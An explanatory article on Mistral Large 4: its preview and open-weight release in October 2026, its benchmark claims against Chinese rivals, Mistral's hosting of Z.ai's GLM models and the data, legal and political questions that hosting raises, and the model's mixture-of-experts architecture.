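# Mistral Large 4 ("Le Chonk"): the October 2026 preview and the release of its weights

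## What Mistral announced and where the model came from

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model from the French company Mistral AI. It takes in text and images and answers in text. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Mistral calls it the largest and most capable model it has built. Customers could first use it on 6 October 2026 through Mistral's servers, and anyone has been able to download it since 29 October. Mistral shortens the name to ML4 and also calls the model "Le Chonk", after internet slang for a very fat cat.

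On 6 October Mistral opened what it called a public preview. Customers reached the model through an API, a service that passes their requests to a model on the provider's machines and sends back the answers. Kitson (2026), in *Mistral says new AI model outperforms Chinese competitors*, reported that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, presented it that day at a conference in Abu Dhabi. In its announcement Mistral promised the weights, the file of learned numbers that lets anyone run the model, for the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, both gave the date as 27 October. Mistral declared the weights open on 29 October, two days after the date reported in the press but within the deadline it had set itself.

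*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Mistral trained the previewed model for three more weeks, using feedback from early customers, before releasing the weights. The name Mistral Large 4 therefore refers to two different models, the preview version of 6 October and the released version of 29 October, and test scores for one do not apply to the other.

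Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Lample is now chief scientist and Lacroix chief technology officer. Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* says the company's mission is to make frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) open to all, and lists HSBC, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French Ministry of Defence among the organisations it works with. Mistral is small by American standards. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* put its last valuation near €11.7 billion, against roughly $965 billion for Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. Mensch conceded that week that "we do not yet own the best language models".

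Mistral competes on quality and on what it calls sovereign AI, where the customer or the country controls the model, data and computing. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) described Large 4 as a bet that European sovereignty can win customers in a race that most people frame as the United States against China.

### How such a model works, and what "open" means

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The parameters are the numbers used in that calculation. Early in training they give useless predictions. The training program compares each prediction with the token that came next in an existing text, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body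 of writing. The final parameter values are called the weights. Large 4's weights would take up about a terabyte of storage at one byte per number.

Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The model uses 49 billion parameters, called active parameters, to process each token, which is less than 5% of its total. The total determines how much memory a machine needs to hold the model, and the number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token requires.

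After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, its attempts are scored, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mistral was still at this stage when it opened the preview. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that the gains from the preview to the released version came from three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

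A company with a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through an API, so it can check requests, change the model or end the service. If it releases an open-weight model instead, people can download the weights, run them on their own machines and train them further. The company cannot take copies back, though a licence may restrict how people use them. "Open source", in its strict sense, requires more than downloadable weights, but Mistral uses "open source" and "open-weight" loosely and switches between them within a single paragraph of its announcement.

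In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks, as Nolan recounts. API customers had no recourse, whereas a company running open weights on its own servers would have been unaffected.

Most of the claims about Large 4 rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare models. Coding scores need some care because they also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs its actions. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Franzen checked the first coding chart that Mistral supplied and could trace the rivals' figures to public sources, but found that the models compared differently on the benchmark's own leaderboard when judged by their best published configurations. Some results for Large 4 come from Mistral itself, and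 others from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models and publishes indexes of general, coding and cybersecurity ability.

### The models before it

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, with about 7 billion parameters, in September 2023. The first Mistral Large followed in February 2024. The table lists the larger models released since then.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Active per token | Licence |
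|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | all | research and non-commercial use only |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 billion | all | modified MIT |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | Mistral's own, a modified MIT |

The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2* that Large 2 was less open than the Llama model Meta had released the day before, because businesses could use it only through Mistral's paid API. Mistral removed that limit on 2 December 2025 by releasing Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the work (Mistral, 2025). Large 4 restores some of the restrictions, since companies that want to offer it as a service to others need a separate agreement with Mistral (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*).

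Large 3 was also Mistral's first mixture of experts since its Mixtral series, and Large 4 is one too. Its total parameter count is more than half again as large as Large 3's, but its active parameter count is only about a fifth larger. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch rather than training Large 3 further. Mistral Small 4, a smaller mixture of experts, came earlier in 2026. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* lists 119 billion parameters, of which 6.5 billion are active, and 128 experts, the same number of experts as in Large 4.

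Medium 3.5 is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter on every token. It has about an eighth as many parameters as Large 4 but uses more than twice as many on each token. It mattered to Mistral mainly because it consolidated the company's models, which had until then been separate for step-by-step reasoning (Magistral) and programming (Devstral 2). LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5* describes it as the first Mistral flagship to combine reasoning, coding and ordinary instruction-following in a single set of weights. Large 4 also does all of these jobs in one model.

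### Le Chaton Fat

The nickname is older than the model. Mistral, whose mascot is a cat, called its chatbot Le Chat (French for "the cat") until 2026, when it renamed it Vibe. Users hated the change and began posting on Mistral's Reddit forum about an imaginary model named "Le Chaton Fat", the fat kitten. By June the joke had spread across the technology world. The Next Web collected some examples: fake benchmark charts that put the cat far ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, a speed of "1000 meows per second", and a mock European Union notice that barred the model for being "too heavy to regulate". Franzen writes that some versions of the joke gave the model more than 30 trillion parameters.

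Mensch joined in with a correction: "It's actually le gros chaton." Marc Andreessen, one of Mistral's investors, helped spread the jokes. According to Maier, a cartoon cat appeared on Vibe's website.

The joke peaked in the same days that Anthropic's models were suspended. The Next Web attributed its success to the suspension, arguing that people used the cat to say they wanted a European model nobody could switch off. That is one journalist's interpretation, and an unpopular new name for a chatbot may have been enough to start the joke. People also had reason to expect a new model, because Mensch had promised an open-weight one for the summer, with early access in July. If he meant Large 4, the October preview missed that schedule.

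Mistral's announcement introduced the model as "Unofficially ML4, very officially: *le Chonk*". Mistral executives told Franzen that the name was a deliberate nod to the people who had been rooting for a giant Mistral model. Asked whether this was the model from the joke, Lample said that one could see it as a first version of the idea, with larger ones to come. Large 4 has about a thirtieth of the parameters attributed to the cat in the joke.

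### The rivals

A trillion parameters was no longer a novelty among open-weight models by October 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot had released one of that size, Kimi K2, in July 2025. At the end of that month Willison wrote that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese laboratories, which in his view had clearly overtaken Mistral, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Most of the models against which Mistral measures Large 4 come from those same laboratories or their neighbours:

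- GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Nolan describes it as the model that people had considered the best open one in the world before Large 4. Mistral also hosts GLM models on its own platform.
- Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to the K2 line.
- The DeepSeek V4 models, from the company DeepSeek. Mistral compared the preview version with V4 Pro, and in its coding charts for the released version it used the newer V4.1 Flash.
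- Qwen 3.8 Max, from Alibaba.
- MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the electronics maker Xiaomi, which matters mostly for cybersecurity.
- Beam, from the American start-up Reflection AI, which announced it on 5 October, one day before Mistral's preview.
- Claude, from Anthropic, and GPT, from OpenAI. These are the closed models, and the ones that appear most often beside Large 4 are Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

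### What Mistral claims

On the day of the preview, Mistral wrote that Large 4 was already "competitive" with the best open models in the world and was "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe". It also said that the model was state of the art among open models in cybersecurity, finance and law, and that it beat even closed models in a few areas, giving the example of visual grounding, which means finding the exact place in an image that a piece of text refers to. These claims were about the preview version, and Stanciuc reported that the results were preliminary and that Mistral expected them to change.

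The first half of the main sentence makes a much weaker claim than the second. Maier advises rereading the second half, about the US and Europe, because it leaves out the strongest open models, which are Chinese. The first half includes them but uses the word "competitive", which can describe a model that trails several others. The preview version was roughly in that position. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported on 9 October that Artificial Analysis had placed it behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Being well ahead of the Western open models is an achievement for a company of Mistral's size, but the leading open models had been coming from outside the US and Europe for more than a year.

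By 29 October Mistral was making a stronger claim about coding, calling the released version the "best open-weight model for coding". Its overall claim, that the model was "among the world's most capable open models", was no stronger than what it had said three weeks before. Stock went further, telling Nolan that it was the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular and coding", although a chart in Mistral's own announcement that day put MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash above it on the Artificial Analysis index for cybersecurity. Maier reports that in the model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, Mistral presents the released version as the best open-weight model from the West and places it behind the leading Chinese ones.

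## The Chinese GLM models on Mistral's platform

Since August 2026, customers have been able to use Z.ai's GLM models through the same API as Mistral's models. Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first* noted that until then Mistral had run only its own models.

On 11 August, Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* named GLM-5.2 as the first third-party open model that the platform would support. Most of the post concerned data centres and computing capacity. GLM-5.3 soon replaced GLM-5.2. Mistral's documentation page for the older model, *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), marks it as deprecated from 29 September and directs customers to GLM-5.3. GLM-5.4 was added on 2 December, the day Z.ai launched it, according to Mistral's *GLM-5.4 is now available*.

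GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts, like Large 4, but smaller. Microsoft's *FW-GLM-5.2* lists 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. GLM-5.4 gets more calculation out of a model of about the same size. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and GLM-5.4 sends it through 28 of those layers twice, which adds reasoning steps without adding weights to store. (Mistral's page gives 750 billion as the number of active parameters in GLM-5.4. That is almost certainly the total, entered under the wrong name.)

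### What happens to a customer's request

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence like Large 3's Apache 2.0. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* notes that the licence has no regional limits. Mistral runs an unmodified copy of the model on its own infrastructure, and customers use it by naming GLM as the model in a request to Mistral's API.

Z.ai need not be involved in that exchange, because running downloaded weights requires no connection to the company that produced them. A customer of Z.ai's own API, by contrast, sends every request to Z.ai. Mistral's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the contract that governs customers' personal data, names Mistral as the processor and does not mention Z.ai. Mistral's announcements also give Z.ai no role in handling requests. The contract is limited evidence, however, because it dates from March, five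 months before the hosting began, and leaves the names of Mistral's sub-processors (outside companies that handle data on its behalf) to a separate list. Z.ai benefits from the arrangement by having more developers build their products around GLM.

Customers choose a region by using one of the three addresses described in Mistral's *Regional inference*. The EU address uses data centres in the European Union and the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), and the US address uses data centres in the United States. The global address is the default and comes with no commitment about location, so customers who don't specify a region have no assurance that their requests are processed in Europe. Mistral lists GLM-5.4 for the EU address.

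The regional commitment covers the processing of input and output text. Mistral may still handle account settings, API keys, billing and usage statistics elsewhere. The commitment also does not cover any workload that depends on a feature the regional addresses lack, such as Mistral's ready-made agents, batch processing or file storage. This particularly affects GLM, which Mistral promotes for coding agents. A customer can build such an agent on the EU address, but has to run the agent software itself and rely on function calling, in which the model's output specifies a tool and the customer's program runs it.

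Mistral promised the same service commitments for third-party models as for its own. The main commitment is 99.5% uptime, which Mistral offers at a higher price through its *Priority Tier*. This allows more than three and a half hours of downtime a month. The commitment covers only organisations that have arranged it with Mistral, models that Mistral has configured for it, and requests up to an agreed volume. Requests above that volume fall back to the standard service, which has no uptime commitment.

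Zero data retention works in a similar way. According to Mistral's *Zero data retention*, customers have to apply for it and give a reason, and Mistral may refuse. The GLM-5.4 announcement makes it sound automatic by listing it among the controls that the model "runs with". Once it is active, Mistral keeps requests and answers only as long as it needs to generate the output. It covers only calls that leave nothing to store, so it excludes agents and saved conversations. It also excludes models in public preview, so it would not have covered the preview version of Large 4. Without zero data retention, the contract lets Mistral monitor API requests for abuse. Separately, Mistral may train its own models on customers' data unless the customer has opted out or the product is opted out by default. A company's use of GLM on Mistral's servers may therefore help improve Mistral's models, but not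 Z.ai's.

In its August post, Mistral stated one exception to the regional commitment, which is that "limited, safeguarded transfers to sub-processors" may take place outside the chosen region. The contract permits such transfers to countries outside the European Economic Area under standard clauses approved by the European Commission or other legal safeguards. Customers can object to a new sub-processor on data-protection grounds within ten days, and if the two sides cannot agree, Mistral may end the contract or withdraw the affected product. Customers may not hear about every change, however. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, found that Mistral had added the United States to the places where Google Cloud, an existing sub-processor, could handle personal data for it. In the same revision, Mistral limited its promise of notice to new or replacement sub-processors,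 which excluded changes like that one. The regional addresses, which Mistral introduced later, give customers more control than they had then. The transfers that the documents describe go to Mistral's contractors, some of them American, and not to China.

### Why Mistral hosts a competitor

Mistral's explanation is that companies no longer build on a single model. They need one for extended reasoning, another for high-volume work and perhaps a third adapted to their own data, and they want all of them under the same controls. The August post quotes a customer, Matan Grinberg, chief executive of the coding company Factory, who said that "different workloads need different models". Kitson (2026), in *Mistral to host external models, GLM first*, gave the example of a company that could use a Mistral model for general tasks and GLM-5.2 for complex programming without a second cloud provider,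 technical integration or round of compliance checks.

A less flattering explanation is that Mistral's own models had fallen behind, and there is good evidence that they had. Willison reported that when GLM-5.2 came out in June, Artificial Analysis scored it at 51 on its general index, ahead of three other Chinese open-weight models at 43 or 44. It was also second on a leaderboard for web programming, behind Anthropic's Fable 5. Mensch conceded that month that Mistral was behind. Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* quotes Lacroix, the chief technology officer, as saying that GLM-5.2 was an excellent open-weight model that everyone loved and that there was no good reason to do without it, which has little to do with different workloads.

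Demand for GLM in Europe was growing before Mistral offered the models. A US order aimed at foreign nationals had led to the June suspension of Anthropic's models, as Kerry (2026) recounts for the Brookings Institution. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described the suspension as an opening for Z.ai. Mistral's customers could already get GLM from other European companies. By 1 July, the French cloud company Scaleway was running GLM-5.2 on European servers for Swiftask, a service that resells access to many models (Swiftask, 2026).

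Large 4 provides a test of both explanations. Mistral added GLM-5.4 on the first possible day, nearly five weeks after the released version of Large 4, so GLM cannot only have been filling a gap until Mistral had a strong model of its own. Mistral's own account does not fit perfectly either. It implies that the two models should be good for different things, but the December page recommends GLM-5.4 "alongside" Large 4 "for both coding and deep agentic work", and Mistral had called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. The idea that Mistral was behind also still holds in a weaker form, since its model card for the released version places Large 4 behind the leading Chinese models.

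Kitson's reading explains the sequence better. Mistral is becoming a supplier of the infrastructure to run models as well as a maker of them, like Amazon with Bedrock and Microsoft with Azure AI Foundry, which both sell other companies' models alongside their own. In the same August post, Mistral began recruiting large companies to commit to its computing capacity for several years, with a target of up to one gigawatt by 2030. Customers who commit for that long will want to know that they can run whichever model is best in three years' time, and Mistral earns money from its machines whether they run GLM or Large 4. Kitson lists Factory, whose chief executive praised the choice of models, among the participants.

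Le Recul also thinks the decision was rational and probably right commercially. It objects that the word "sovereign" in these contracts now covers a model that Mistral did not design and that comes from a country Europe is supposed to become less dependent on. It adds that Mistral's flagship had already drawn on Chinese research. Researchers who compared the configuration files found that Large 3 used the architecture of DeepSeek V3, with the same number of layers but half as many experts, each twice as large. Large 3 has its own tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, which suggests that Mistral trained the model from scratch rather than from DeepSeek's weights. Borrowing a published design is common in the field, but hosting GLM goes further because the weights themselves come from Z.ai.

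### Answers on subjects sensitive to Beijing

Those numbers determine how the model answers, and moving them to a European data centre does not change them. For *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) collected 4,409 answers from several models between 23 and 31 October. The questions covered subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan, in languages including French, English and Chinese. He reached the Mistral and GLM models through Mistral's API. He classed 64% of GLM's answers in Chinese as propaganda or refusals, and 47% of its answers in English.

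The percentages depend on his choice of questions and his judgement of what counts as propaganda, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would run into the problem. The English figure is more worrying for a European customer because it means the behaviour also affects people who write in English.

Mistral's own models also did badly, but only in Chinese. Asked in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang, Mistral Medium answered "no" or denied that they exist 69 times out of 70. It never did so in ten answers in French and English, and American models did so in 2 of 138 answers. Large 4 refused in Chinese to write a tweet, a poster or a tribute for the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, and sometimes cited Chinese law. The tests began before 29 October and ended after it, so it is unclear whether those refusals came from the preview or the released version. These results weaken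 the idea that choosing a European model is enough to avoid the problem, although GLM differs from Large 4 in that its results extend to English.

Most European customers will use GLM to write software and never ask it about Tibet. Mendès France argues that the bias can also affect code, citing a 2025 test in which the security company CrowdStrike found that a DeepSeek model produced insecure code 27% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% without any such mention. That result is about DeepSeek, and GLM would have to be tested separately to see whether it does the same.

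Mistral did not answer his questions. He also found Chinese models on offer at OVHcloud, Scaleway, IONOS and Deutsche Telekom, and none of the hosts he checked warned its customers. *IA : « Les modèles chinois s’affirment comme des alternatives »* (Ducellier, 2026) likewise describes Chinese models as having won over France's sovereign providers and influenced Mistral's strategy. Adding a warning to the model's page would take Mistral very little effort. Retraining GLM to remove the bias would take more, and Mistral would have to give up its promise to serve the model unmodified.

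### Zhipu on the US Entity List

Z.ai has been under American trade restrictions since long before Mistral took on its models. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2025), the US Commerce Department added Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, also known as Zhipu AI, and nine related companies to its Entity List, effective 16 January 2025. The department's stated reason was that they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business, in a statement that Geopolitechs reproduced.

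The Entity List restricts what people may supply to a company. Anyone who wants to send Zhipu an item covered by the US export rules needs a licence, which the department refuses by default. The rules cover American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products that depend on them, so the listing mainly affects advanced chips. It does not prohibit people from using what Zhipu makes. When Mistral downloads GLM, it receives something from Zhipu rather than supplying it, so the restriction does not cover the download.

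American companies appear to read the rule in the same way. NVIDIA offers GLM-5.2 as a trial service and describes it as ready for commercial use, and Microsoft's catalogue offers a version run by Fireworks. Both NVIDIA and Microsoft are more directly exposed to the Commerce Department than Mistral is. Their conduct is not a legal ruling, but they would probably not take the risk if hosting the published weights broke the rule. Offering GLM-5.4 on launch day suggests that Mistral had some contact with Z.ai beforehand. Mistral would have needed a licence if it sent controlled American technology to Z.ai as part of that contact, but nothing in its announcements indicates that it did.

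The newer American measures also affect what Z.ai can obtain. In November 2026 The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that Washington had restricted Chinese developers' access to data centres abroad, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could be delayed from November into 2027 as a result. Mistral can keep running the GLM models it has, but may have to wait longer for the next major one.

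### Whether Washington told partners to choose sides

On 14 August, three days after Mistral's post, Martina (2026), in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, reported for Reuters that the US was preparing to ask its partners to pick a camp. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Reuters had seen an undated draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first, and the department declined to comment. Le Recul went further than the original report, writing that Washington announced the plan four days after Mistral's post.

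The draft warns governments that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica, the American-led coalition, and a competing initiative. It does not name China, but the obvious target is the AI cooperation organisation that Xi Jinping launched in July. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. A French company does not join a competing initiative by running a published Chinese model, and the reported text does not demand that companies stop running such models. However, the coalition aims, among other things, to reduce its members' reliance on adversaries for AI models, chips and minerals, so a later demand of that kind would be consistent with its aims.

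American officials had already criticized the European approach. In June Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). In the same article Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. Mendès France notes that US House committees questioned Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor in April, and the delivery company DoorDash in July, about their use of Chinese models. Those companies are American, but a European bank or manufacturer with a large American business might reasonably wonder whether its own use of GLM will attract similar questions.

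China could also cut off the supply. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported in October that two Chinese ministries had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, aimed at tools for cyberattacks and for finding software vulnerabilities. Reuters had reported in August that Beijing was weighing limits on foreign access to some of the country's leading models. If such limits covered weights, Mistral could keep the copies it already has, but it could not offer GLM-5.5.

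## How the model is built

Large 4's weights, unlike GLM's, are Mistral's own, but its design draws heavily on work from other laboratories, especially DeepSeek. The preview and released versions appear to share that design, since Mistral's documentation for the preview and Maier's account of the released version give the same parameter counts. Further training between the two versions changed the parameters' values but not their number.

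### One token through a layer

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers, each with two parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. The feed-forward part is one large network in a dense model, while a mixture of experts uses many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them.

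In Large 4 the router chooses four of 128 experts for each token, and one further expert, the shared expert, always runs. The steps are as follows:

1. The router compares the token's vector with a learned vector for each of the 128 experts, which gives 128 scores.
2. It keeps the four highest scores. The other 124 experts do no work for this token.
3. It converts the four scores into shares that add up to one.
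4. The four chosen experts and the shared expert each process the token's vector.
5. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its share, adds up the results together with the shared expert's output, and adds that sum to the vector that came in.

Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives the standard formula for this calculation. With the chosen experts numbered 1 to 4, it is:

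y = x + E₀(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + g₃E₃(x) + g₄E₄(x)

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)]

- x is the token's vector when it reaches the experts, and y is the vector that leaves them.
- E₀(x) is the output of the shared expert.
- E₁(x) to E₄(x) are the outputs of the four chosen experts.
- sᵢ is the router's score for expert i, and gᵢ is that expert's share.
- exp is the exponential function, which makes every share positive and favours the higher scores.

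If the four best scores were 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the shares would be 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. Models differ in how they turn scores into shares, so Large 4 may use a different rule.

Each layer has its own router and experts, so a token can take a different route at every layer. The router chooses four of 128 experts, which allows about 10.7 million combinations per layer. Mixtral, Mistral's earlier series, chose two of eight, which allows only 28. Mistral's documentation calls the new design "granular" because the experts are small and numerous, and the router can combine them finely. Li traces the idea to DeepSeekMoE, an earlier DeepSeek design that split large experts into smaller ones and added shared experts. A shared expert can hold what every token needs, so the other experts don't each have to learn it. Shared experts are optional, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has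 128 small experts and no shared one.

"Expert" is a slightly misleading word, since nobody assigns one expert to law and another to French. The router and the experts learn together. An expert learns nothing from a token that the router sends elsewhere, so one that receives few tokens can stay weak and continue to receive few. Developers counter this by penalising uneven use during training or by adjusting the router's scores. Li points out that even use does not show that the experts have learned usefully different things.

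### Reconciling the published sizes

Mistral's repository on Hugging Face, where people download the weights, is named Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B. "A52B" stands for 52 billion active parameters, although Mistral's documentation gives 49 billion. Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, a version for running on local machines, also uses the larger number. Maier attributes the difference to the embedding and output layers, which the 52 billion include. The embedding layer is a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the output layer turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Some counts leave out both layers because they sit at the two ends of the stack.

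These figures are enough to estimate how the parameters divide. Let R be the parameters in the routed experts (the 128 that the router chooses from, across all layers), and let S be everything that always runs, both in billions. Then:

R + S = 1,050

(4/128)R + S = 52

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves (124/128)R = 998, so R is about 1,030 and S is about 20. Each token uses about 32 billion parameters in its chosen experts and about 20 billion in the rest of the model. The second equation uses 52 rather than 49 because the total in the first equation presumably also includes the embedding and output layers.

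If the shared expert is the same size as a routed one, it accounts for about 8 billion of the 20 billion (1,030 billion / 128). The embedding and output layers take about 3 billion, which leaves roughly 9 billion for attention and everything else.

The calculation assumes that all routed experts are the same size and that everything outside them runs for every token. The second assumption fails for the part of the model that processes images, which doesn't run when a request contains only text. Removing its 1.6 billion parameters from the total lowers R by less than 2 billion and hardly changes S. Rounding in the published figures matters about as much, and could put S anywhere from 19 to 21. The embedding layer is unusual because the model looks up a single row of the table for each token and does almost no calculation with the rest.

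The configuration file that comes with a model's weights gives the dimensions needed for an exact count. For Large 3, the two equations closely match a count based on its listed dimensions. The model catalogue ApX lists Large 3 with 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers, and 128 routed experts per layer, of which four run. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 4,096 numbers, or 88 million parameters. If the first three layers are dense, as they are in DeepSeek V3, the other 58 contain 654 billion parameters in routed experts. Mistral's model card lists 673 billion total parameters and 39 billion active parameters for Large 3's language model, and with those figures the equations also give an R of 654 billion.

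For Large 3, S comes out between 18 and 19 billion. Mistral therefore added about 376 billion parameters to the routed experts in Large 4 and hardly enlarged anything else.

### What sparsity saves

Large 4 uses 4.7% of its parameters on each token, compared with 6.1% for Large 3. These figures are not quite comparable, because Large 3's 41 billion active parameters include its image encoder. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* repeats the 41 billion figure without separating the encoder from the language model. Large 3's language model alone uses 5.8%, and Large 4 uses 5.0% if the count includes the embedding and output layers. Large 4 is sparser by either set of figures, though its router picks one expert in 32, as Large 3's does. The share fell because the experts grew while the part of the model that always runs did not.

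Some Chinese models are sparser. Kimi K2's router selects eight of 384 experts, and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists a model with the same number of active parameters as Large 4 but 50% more total parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 4.7% |
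| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

Using only a small share of the parameters for each token saves computation. A model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token, so Large 4 needs about 98 billion operations per token (2 × 49 billion). A dense model with 1.05 trillion parameters would need 2.1 trillion, about 21 times as many. Mistral's dense Medium 3.5 needs about 256 billion. These figures exclude attention, which adds a lot of computation for long texts.

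Sparsity saves no memory, because the next token may need any of the experts and the machine has to keep all of them in memory. It also reduces data movement by less than the active share suggests. A busy server processes tokens from many users at once, and each token uses its own set of four experts. If the choices were random, 100 tokens would together use about 96% of the experts in a layer, so the machine would have to read nearly all of that layer's parameters. In a model this large, the experts are also spread across several chips. A token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Li describes this traffic as a main bottleneck of such designs. DeepSeek-V2 reduced it by limiting each token to experts on a small number of devices.

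### Images in, text out

Large 4 processes images with a vision encoder, a separate network of 1.6 billion parameters, or about 0.15% of the model. Such an encoder cuts an image into small squares and turns each square into a vector. After further processing, these vectors have the same form as the ones the language model uses for tokens, and the model handles the two together. For a sense of scale, the encoder in Small 4 accepts images of up to 1,540 by 1,540 pixels, according to vLLM, and cuts them into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, or 12,100 squares for the largest image. Encoders often merge neighbouring squares before passing them on, since every vector takes up room in the context.

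Large 3 had a bigger encoder, with 2.5 billion parameters, so any improvement in how Large 4 handles images must come from the training or from the much larger language model that interprets the encoder's output. Mistral calls Large 4 "natively multimodal", a phrase developers generally use for models that learn from text and images together, rather than text models given an encoder later.

The model produces only text because its output layer scores only text tokens. Large 4 can describe a photograph, give the coordinates of an object in it, or write a program that draws a chart. To produce a picture or speech, a customer would have to connect it to another model.

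### A context of one million tokens

The context is the text a model can take into account at once, including its own output. Mistral's documentation lists a context of one million tokens for the preview of Large 4, and Maier gives the same length for the released version. For Large 3, Mistral (2025) listed 256,000 tokens.

Long contexts take a lot of computation and memory because of attention. For every token, each layer calculates a key, which is used to measure the token's relevance, and a value, which contains the information to pass on. For a new token, the layer also calculates a query, compares it with the key of every earlier token, and gives more weight to the values whose keys match best. The program stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

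An ordinary attention design would need an enormous cache at this length. Large 3, for example, makes 128 of these comparisons in parallel in each layer, and each one has a key and a value of 128 numbers each. An ordinary cache would therefore hold 32,768 numbers per token in every layer, or about 2 million across all 61 layers. For a single user's text of one million tokens, it would hold about 2 trillion numbers, nearly twice the number of parameters in Large 4.

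DeepSeek's solution, multi-head latent attention, is to store one short vector per token and layer and reconstruct the keys and values from it. In Large 3 that vector has 512 numbers. The cache for a million tokens shrinks by a factor of 64, to about 31 billion numbers. (DeepSeek's version also stores a small vector for each token's position, which adds about an eighth.)

Large 4 probably uses latent attention, since both Large 3 and Small 4 do. Mistral's documentation gives Large 4's context length but doesn't describe its attention. NVIDIA's training code for Mistral's models, *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.model*, implements latent attention under the general name "Mistral 4". The default settings in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.configuration* compress the keys and values to 256 numbers, but those settings match Small 4's size, and Mistral may have chosen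 others for Large 4.

A model must also handle positions far beyond those in most of its training texts. Small 4 reaches 256,000 tokens with YaRN, which rescales the position signals so that a model trained on shorter texts can use longer ones. NVIDIA's code adds a rule from Meta's Llama 4 that adjusts the strength of attention based on a token's position. Large 4 may use both, though its context is four times as long as Small 4's.

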